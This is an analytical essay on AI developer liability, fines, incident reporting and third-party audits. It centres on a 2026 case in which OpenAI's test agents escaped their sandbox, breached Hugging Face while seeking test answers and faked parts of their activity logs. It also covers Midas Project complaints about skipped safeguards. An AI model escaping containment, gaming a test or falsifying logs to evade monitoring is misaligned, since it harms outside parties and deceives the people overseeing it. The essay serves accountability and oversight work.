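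A legislature can base a fine on how careless the developer was and how much it saved, rather than on anyone's loss, and raise it to allow for the chance that the breach goes undiscovered. If regulators discover one breach in four, a developer that saves $5 million by skipping a test has a financial reason to run the test only if the fine exceeds $20 million. California's $1 million fine for a single violation would be too small even if discovery were certain, although bad publicity might add to the deterrent. The $10 million fine in the earlier version of SB 53 would have been enough if the chance of discovery was better than even. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

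Under SB 53, an employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that punishes her for reporting a serious danger, and the court may award her lawyers' fees. A private claim belongs here because the company had a duty to her in particular not to retaliate, and she may have lost her job or a promotion.

The state can fine a developer without first finding a victim. But the fine does not prove that the developer wronged nobody, since the state also fines people for assault. Fines depend on officials who are willing to bring the case. If California's attorney general decides not to sue, no member of the public can collect the penalty instead.

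A fine also does not make the model safer. To do that, an authority needs power over the model itself. The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. British inspectors can likewise stop work that threatens serious injury. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power over a model already on sale.

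## Two OpenAI cases from 2026, judged step by step

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In February and again in September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without following its own safety rules, although nobody claims those releases hurt anyone. The four questions about the skipped test apply to both cases.

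### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's servers. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the public uses. The company detected and stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose AI was responsible.

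On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the intruders were its own models. It had been measuring how well they could hack, using the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. To find the upper limit of their abilities, it had made them less likely than usual to refuse requests and run them without some safeguards that customers' versions have. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had directed them to attack another company.

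OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a longer account. In late May, a team at the company noticed an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) reaching the internet against the rules and using an improvised message board. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal system. Security staff made repairs and the company resumed its hacking tests, but the leaders handling the problem did not know what the team had seen in May. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

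California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This differs from OpenAI's published accounts, and if it is true, OpenAI's monitoring was worse than those accounts suggest. OpenAI's internal messages from 16 to 21 July would probably show which version is right.

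### Hugging Face's own complaint

The breach harmed Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. Like the Jacques with their snowy field, Hugging Face would have had a complaint even if the intrusion had done no damage. But the firm that crossed the Jacques' field chose to do so, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is more like a man whose dog gets through a broken fence and bites a neighbour. He has wronged the neighbour if he should have mended the fence, which depends on what he could have foreseen.

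The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape and carry out such an elaborate plan. Both could be right, because people often fail to expect what they ought to have foreseen. OpenAI could not have named Hugging Face in advance, any more than Parfit's archer could have named the stranger in the wood. But after May, people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet. Agents that are good at hacking and are looking for the answers to a test endanger anyone who might be storing those answers, and a platform where people share AI datasets is an obvious place to look. Even on Cardozo's narrower view of negligence, Hugging Face seems to have been within the range of the danger.

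Hugging Face can also decide what would put things right. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI for several remedies. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that they included $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of details for others to study. Hugging Face could accept less or forgive OpenAI altogether, but that would settle only its own claim. OpenAI found that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. In two of these, the models only read what was there, which is rather like Ripstein's nap. The owners of those accounts have complaints too.

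### What remains when those complaints are settled

Even if OpenAI satisfied Hugging Face and every account holder, it would still have endangered everyone else whose systems the agents might have attacked. We can't repeat the arithmetic of the skipped test, because nobody has published an estimate of how likely a serious attack was or how many people it might have affected. Most individuals probably faced only a small risk of serious loss from these tests, so the case for counting their complaints together matters here too.

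California's lawsuit treats the danger as a wrong to the public as a whole. It relies partly on public nuisance law, which in California covers conditions that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The Attorney General seeks court orders and civil penalties on behalf of "the People". A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI and four other developers, also seeking a court order. The claims in both suits are still allegations, but neither suit depends on Hugging Face being the only party with a grievance.

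The case that OpenAI was careless rests mostly on its own admissions. It had a reason to weaken the models' refusals, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because reading a model's written reasoning need not change its score. OpenAI already had software that checked the reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but it did not run the software on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

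Suppose, for illustration, that the monitoring would have cost $1 million and that a breach does $100 million of damage, the value of the computing power Delangue requested. The monitoring would then have been worth its cost if, based on what OpenAI knew at the time, it would lower the chance of a breach by at least one percentage point. Before May, someone at OpenAI might have argued that the chance of a breach was below 1%. That would have been much harder to argue after agents had reached the internet and then caused an outage.

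OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the isolated environment, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. This partly excuses the first escape, but it is less of an excuse for restarting the tests in July, after the company had repaired the system without understanding what the agents had been doing there. OpenAI already had a plan for responding to safety incidents, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that a team had noticed in May. Whether the plan was inadequate or staff did not follow it, this was more than a slip. OpenAI concedes that it was slow to respond to early signs and writes that the incident "should never have occurred".

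It is less clear whether OpenAI was negligent or reckless. The Attorney General alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs that agents had escaped, but only ignoring them would have been reckless. The outside investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, cannot settle this. Mission Local reports that they examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded.

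OpenAI may also have broken its own policy. Experts quoted in July by Nolan (2026) thought the models might have reached the level of danger at which that policy required OpenAI to pause their development. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI had rated the research model before July, and when.

### If the agents had reached no one

If Hugging Face's defences had held, or the agents had found nothing of interest on the internet, OpenAI would still have made the same decisions on the same evidence. Its process would have been just as careless, and its breach of any duty to the public just as real, but different parties could have complained. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face and narrowly failed, the company would have been in much the same position as the sleeper in the roulette case. If they had attacked nobody, no single company would have had more than a weak complaint.

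Events similar to this variant have happened. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those episodes may have affected nobody, but they are still evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. The figure is hard to weigh without knowing how many tests the company ran and how far the agents got each time.

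### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so it could have counted only as the fourth kind of incident on California's list, which concerns models that deceive their developer.

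Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in July, thought the answer was unclear. The fourth kind has three elements:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round its controls or monitoring. They thought this possible, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. They thought this arguably true, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
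- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought this the hardest to show, because the financial loss was limited and nobody was injured.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the second element more strictly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deception itself.

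Evidence that emerged after the hearing strengthens the case for reporting. Mission Local reports METR's finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deception. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which makes it harder to deny that the incident revealed a greater risk. Neither point is conclusive, since a model can falsify a log without posing a risk of mass death. But on 10 August, the state's officials did not yet have the reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that the authorities often can't learn without a report.

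New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words as California, so the same doubts arise under their laws. The case is clearer under the European Union's AI Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. Because the Act defines serious incidents by their results, it would be harder to argue that an equally careless test that reached nobody had to be reported.

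### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the request, which would require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. OpenAI would count only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information as such an incident.

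The word "could" improves on the present law because it would seem to cover a failed attack. But the limit to third parties leaves a gap. In the same July incident, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers, and it isn't obvious that the proposed definition would cover this unless the agents also threatened someone outside the company.

Some people suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the new costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he added that the safeguards might be needed anyway. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, so the objection matters mainly if legislators extend the new rules to smaller firms. A rule that benefits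 OpenAI can also be good for the public. OpenAI made the request near the end of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The company uses its main set of safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, to rate how dangerous a model could be in areas such as cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises in the framework to put safeguards in place before releasing any model rated "high." GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as high in cybersecurity.

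The Midas Project complained that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework calls for protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put this protection in place before the release, and argued that SB 53 made that commitment legally binding.

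OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's top score on a benchmark of autonomous work.

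OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in the two ratings. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of high cyber capability, but it applied the high rating anyway. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, but it concluded that the model lacked that ability and didn't need the extra safeguards. OpenAI may have had good evidence for treating the two abilities differently, but a judge would need to see it.

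OpenAI published its reading of the rule with the model, so it was not hiding what it had done. But the timing is awkward, because OpenAI clarified the rule only with the release that the rule might have delayed. A memo giving the same reading, written before anyone had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, would largely answer the charge. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships.

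### The September complaint about missing risk assessments

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. That complicates the February complaint, since a court would first have to decide whether the older Preparedness Framework was legally binding when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. The new framework covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing risk for each danger except manipulation.

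The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, this older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

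The complaint about tiers is weaker than the complaint about loss of control. In the new framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and does not clearly promise to publish a tier for each model. But it does say that it currently estimates the risk of losing control and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. If it published nothing about loss of control for Astra, in the safety report or elsewhere, it seems to have broken that promise.

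How serious this is depends on whether OpenAI had made the assessment. If it had, and the executives who approved Astra had read it, they were properly informed and the fault was in keeping the public uninformed. If nobody had made one, OpenAI released a very capable model without assessing a danger that its own rules required it to examine.

Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, but the suit centres on the Hugging Face breach, and its title page cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

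Nobody has identified a person whom either alleged lapse put in particular danger. Those who relied on OpenAI's published rules, such as a business that chose its models because of them, might have a complaint similar to one about a broken promise. For everyone else, the duty to follow a published framework seems to be owed to the public as a whole, since only the Attorney General can seek the penalty for breaching it.

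| | Hugging Face breach | Same failure, reaching no one | Midas Project complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI wrong anyone in particular? | Yes, Hugging Face and the owners of other accounts | Perhaps, if an attack nearly succeeded | Nobody identified so far |
| Does it matter how many people were exposed? | Yes, but the odds are unknown | Yes, but the odds are unknown | Only if the alleged lapses left a real danger |
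| Did it breach a duty to the public? | Probably | Probably | February: disputed. September: probably, if it published nothing on loss of control |
| Was its process careless? | Yes | Yes | Unclear in both |
| Which unpublished facts could change the verdict? | Who understood the May warning, and why the tests resumed | The same, and how close the agents came to harming someone | How OpenAI read its rule before February, and whether it assessed Astra for loss of control |

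## What an audit of a developer should cover

Regulators and courts can act against a careless developer only if somebody finds out about the carelessness. Nobody outside the company knew about the skipped test, and none of the 100 million people exposed had heard of the danger. No one had died, and the only evidence was in the developer's own files. Whether an outside auditor would have found it depends on the audit scope, meaning the systems, decisions, records and people the auditor examines.

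### Starting from harms or from decisions

An auditor can start from harms, by collecting records of injuries, complaints, lawsuits and insurance claims and tracing their causes. This takes little work and directs attention to dangers that are certainly real. But in the case of the skipped test, the auditor would have found no complaints and had nothing to report. Even if a few users had died after following the model's advice, their families might never have connected the deaths with the model.

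An auditor can instead start from a particular release decision and ask what the developer knew, what it had planned to do and who approved the launch. In the skipped-test case, the auditor would have found a $5 million test in the plan, no results from it, and an approval to release the model anyway. The auditor would then ask who cancelled the test and whether they knew the odds, to establish whether the developer had been negligent or reckless.

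Starting from decisions has a weakness too, because it can miss dangers that nobody at the developer thought of. Nobody will have planned a test for such a danger, so auditors won't find a planned test that was never run. Users may notice the danger first, so auditors should read their complaints for signs of what the developer overlooked, and should keep looking even if there are no complaints.

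### Why the whole company is in scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous process in which outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit needs to do both, because a developer that promises very little can keep all its promises and still be careless. The auditors must have deep and secure access to information that the public can't see. The paper uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

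Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. Auditors may examine a well-behaved public model while the company uses a riskier one internally. They may test a model before the company gives it new tools or loosens a filter. They may find each component safe without noticing that the combination is dangerous. Or they may approve the public product's security even though thieves could copy the model's weights from a poorly protected research server.

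The proposed scope includes internal use, information security and decision-making as well as released products. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an audit of only OpenAI's released products could have missed the danger. Auditors also need to know who writes a company's safety documents and what those people stand to gain, because that affects how much anyone should trust the documents.

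Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But those were mostly tests of models, and nobody has yet measured what audits of whole companies achieve. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing.

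### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. A higher level doesn't mean the company is safer, since auditors could conclude with very high confidence that a company is careless. The paper describes its cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Time | Main access | Estimated cost | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
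|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, written statements, a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring problems | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Negligence, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
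| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, decision and relevant internal message | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

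Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

An AAL-1 audit might not have uncovered the skipped test, because the auditors would largely have trusted a written statement that testing was complete. They might, however, have noticed the model's dangerous behaviour themselves. At AAL-2, they would have read release checklists and decision records, so they would probably have noticed the missing result if the release was in their sample. If managers had forged the result, detecting the forgery might have required an AAL-3 audit.

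### What to examine, and in what order

AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level likely to be useful for a developer whose carelessness has hurt nobody. The scope in the table below would fit within AAL-2. Before they start, auditors should agree with the developer on who will receive which findings, because their contract will normally require them to keep findings confidential. Auditors should directly tell people who have a complaint of their own, and report breaches of the law to a regulator. The public should be able to learn of any breach of a duty that the developer owed to no one in particular.

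| What to examine | Fault it can reveal | Who is owed the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Groups exposed to risk | Not finding out who was in danger | Any group at unusually high risk; otherwise the public |
| Release decisions | Giving evidence no weight, or not taking a precaution the managers had accepted | The regulator if danger remains, and the public |
| Conduct compared with the safety framework | Breaking a rule, or rewriting it to permit a release | The regulator that enforces the framework, and customers who relied on it |
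| Near misses and waived tests | Ignoring a warning, or choosing not to learn more | Anyone who narrowly escaped harm, and the regulator |
| Public statements | Hiding a lack of care | The public, and any regulator the developer misled |
| Objections from staff | Disregarding a known danger, or punishing someone for raising it | The employee, if managers punished them; the public, if the danger was real |

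Auditors should begin by writing their own list of the groups exposed, before they see the developer's. The list should include people who have never used the model, such as a patient whose doctor consults it or a company whose servers an AI agent might reach during a test. For each group, the auditors should estimate its size, each member's chance of harm and how much its members gain from the release, and note whether anyone consulted the group. A group missing from the developer's list may be the most important finding of the audit, since on Wallace's and Kumar's accounts a developer can wrong people by never considering them.

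Auditors can use the list to see which dangers the managers should have considered when they approved the release. They should then work backwards from the launch to find out who signed the approval, what that person had read, when each test result arrived and which result would have stopped the launch. Dates are especially useful because they show whether managers committed to a launch before they saw the evidence. Auditors should treat a decision to use a model internally, or to restart a suspended test, in the same way as a public release.

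To compare a decision with the safety framework, auditors need the version in force that day and anything staff had written about how to interpret it. Auditors should report separately on whether the developer followed the framework and whether the framework was good enough. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare a company's practices with the law and with industry best practice.

To find waived tests, auditors can compare the tests in the plan with the results on file. They can also check budgets and computing schedules, because a large test costs money and uses computers, and it is hard to remove every trace of both. For each waiver, they should ask who granted it, why, and until when. A rising number of waivers may show that the company has come to treat its tests as optional. Auditors should also search outage reports and security alerts for near misses, because the staff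 who dealt with an incident may not have realised how close it came to causing harm.

Auditors should then compare what the company told the public, its investors and lawmakers with what its staff wrote to each other in the same weeks. A difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a test result that arrived in between. If it doesn't, the auditors should find out who approved the public statement and what that person had read.

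Interviews with people who objected should come last, when the auditors know enough to ask precise questions. The auditors should choose the interviewees themselves, include former employees, and keep managers out of the room. Dissenters are often wrong, and every ambitious organisation has disagreements, so auditors should focus on whether someone with the power to stop the release answered the objection before the launch. If nobody at a large developer ever objected, auditors should ask whether staff felt able to. They must also report the interviews carefully, because quoting the only engineer who opposed a launch identifies that engineer.

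A developer may refuse to hand over some of these records. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions if the developer has no adequate justification for refusing, and they say existing auditing standards provide for this. If auditors didn't draw such conclusions, a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

### How much a clean sample proves

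Auditors can seldom read the file on every decision, so they have to rely on samples. Suppose they choose 30 release decisions at random and find no skipped steps. If the developer skips a step in a fraction *p* of its decisions, and the decisions are independent, the chance of finding 30 clean files is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Even after a clean sample, then, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the developer skips a step in no more than about 9.5% of its decisions.

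The auditors would need 299 clean files to bring the upper limit down to 1%, which may be more release decisions than the developer has ever made. If it has made only 40, then 30 clean files are better evidence than the formula suggests, because only ten files remain unread. But if two of the 40 files contained a skipped step, a random sample of 30 would miss both about 5.8% of the time, so the auditors could not quite rule that out at 95% confidence.

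These figures assume that the auditors recognise every skipped step in the files they check. If they recognise only half, the upper limit from 30 apparently clean files doubles to about 19%. The figures also assume that the auditors choose the files themselves, since 30 files chosen by the developer show only that it has 30 good files.

A random sample is a poor way to find a single disastrous decision. If the developer skipped a vital test for one of its 300 releases, a random sample of 30 releases has only a 10% chance of including that release. Auditors should therefore examine every decision about the most dangerous models and every waived test, and sample only the rest.

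### Grading a finding when nobody was hurt

After an accident, people usually judge how serious a fault was by the injuries. When no one was injured, auditors can give each finding two grades, one for the danger and one for the fault.

The grade for danger should depend on how much expected harm the missing precaution would have removed, given the evidence at the time, and on what the precaution would have cost. On the earlier figures, the skipped test would have removed $100 million of expected harm for $5 million, so skipping it would deserve a high danger grade even though everyone survived. Similarly, American financial auditors must grade a weakness in how a company checks its accounts by whether it could reasonably allow a serious error, whether or not any error has occurred.

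The grade for fault should depend on what people at the developer knew and did, and could range from a slip, through negligence and recklessness, to deliberate concealment. If an engineer's honest mistake in a calculation hid the risk of an epidemic, the danger is grave but the fault is slight. The developer should withdraw the model at once, but it may have no reason to punish anybody. If an executive falsely told the public that the company had completed a trivial test, the fault is serious even though the danger is slight. The company can run the test later, but the auditors should recheck everything else the executive has signed. A single combined grade would make these two findings look alike, although they call for different responses.

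Later events should affect the grades for danger and fault differently. If the developer runs the missing test after the audit and the model passes, the remaining danger is small, but the original decision was just as careless. If the developer repeats a lapse that auditors have already reported, its fault is greater the second time because it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

When nobody can estimate the danger, the auditors can report the break-even probability, along with the evidence that the true probability was higher or lower. This is more informative than a label such as "medium risk".

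### The case for a narrower scope

Many developers would prefer auditors to test finished models and leave their internal decisions alone. They have some good reasons.

The most obvious objection to a broad audit is its cost, which includes the auditors' fees and the time safety staff spend answering questions and finding documents. But if a $1 million AAL-2 audit had led the developer to run the skipped test, it would have brought a net gain of $95 million. The audit would have been worth its fee if it had more than about a 1.1% chance of doing so. The case for a broad audit is strongest for developers with very many users or very capable models. A small company whose product could do little damage might reasonably have a much narrower audit. If audits are voluntary, careful developers may bear a cost that careless rivals avoid, which is a reason to require audits of all large developers.

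Trade secrets raise a more difficult problem, since a thief could bribe or hack anyone with access to a model's weights. Companies in other industries let outsiders read sensitive documents in secure rooms without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, but report that the secure software for testing models had so far run only on small systems. However, auditors rarely need a model's weights to learn who cancelled a test. Minutes, budgets and approvals reveal far less to a competitor than weights do, so secrecy is a better reason to restrict tests of the model's internals than to leave the developer's decisions out of the audit.

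A broader audit can also become a box-ticking exercise, as critics may point out, if auditors only check whether each document exists. Auditors can reduce this risk by following one decision from start to finish, as an investigator would, and by changing their plans when something looks odd. Companies already pay cybersecurity testers to search creatively for weaknesses instead of working through a fixed list. Narrow audits can have the same problem, because a developer audited only against its own framework can write one that is easy to follow.

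The most serious objection to auditing a developer's decisions is that nobody elected the auditors. Whether a new model's benefits justify its risks is partly a question of values, and technical experts have no special authority to answer it. Auditors can often avoid answering it by reporting what a decision implies. For example, skipping a $5 million test that would have saved ten lives on average makes financial sense only if a life is worth less than $500,000. Auditors can report this figure and let regulators or the public judge it. They must still make value judgements when they choose which dangers to investigate. But leaving decisions out of the audit would leave such judgements to the developer, which has money at stake and was not elected either.

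### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

If a developer chooses its own auditor, it can look for one known to be lenient. It can also limit the questions in the contract, argue over the draft report and hire somebody else the following year. An honest auditor may soften a finding without quite noticing, because losing the client would mean dismissing colleagues. The problem is worse when there are few clients. An accounting firm with thousands of customers loses little income if one leaves, but a firm that audits only five frontier developers, all paying the same fee, would lose a fifth.

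Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the Enron case as partly reassuring, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too, and other auditors know that one fraud can destroy them. But that threat works only if bad audits are discovered. Enron's false accounts came to light when the company ran out of money. If a developer releases a dangerous model and by luck nobody is hurt, no such event exposes the auditor who approved it, so concern for their reputation restrains auditors least in these cases.

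An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can help. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than a company's reasons for cancelling a test.

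A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by charging every large developer a fee and assigning each one an auditor for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from outside the company at AAL-3 but not at lower levels. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body to oversee the auditors. A regulator that assigns auditors could become political or choose badly, so it should publish its reasons for each choice. It would still gain less from a lenient report than the developer would.

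### What the states require

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, starting on 1 January 2028. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and California and New York have no similar requirement.

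DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the annual audit that Illinois will require. A developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must also recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. The law doesn't define "internal controls", so an auditor could examine how managers approve releases or look only at the organisation chart.

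The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, but it chooses the redactions, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. The audit also covers only compliance, not the quality of the framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so if the skipped test concerned bad advice that would kill users one at a time, an auditor could fully comply with the Illinois law without examining that test.

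Transparency Coalition reports that California legislators passed two bills in 2026, one to develop standards for auditing organisations and another to create a public registry that auditors must join before they offer or carry out AI audits. These bills regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for assessing AI. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license auditors.

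### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further by creating two separate audits. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks and practices were adequate.

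The second audit is much closer to the scope set out above. It covers internal use as well as public releases. The verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The reports must identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness", whether or not anyone has been hurt. Officials could also demand the full text and the supporting material.

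Developers would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers. In the annual audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of another contract. Verifiers would have an added reason to be strict, because the government must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

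The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The objection about unelected auditors is strongest here, because the verifier would have to compare benefits to some people with dangers to others. Contractualists would also object to that comparison. The bill uses the same thresholds for catastrophe as Illinois, so neither audit would cover scattered deaths from bad advice.

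CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside audits. The support fits OpenAI's request for a stronger law in California, but the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports for catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws that impose such duties.

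Congress may not pass the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### The White House accord

The earliest deadline comes from an unenforceable agreement. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that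 month.

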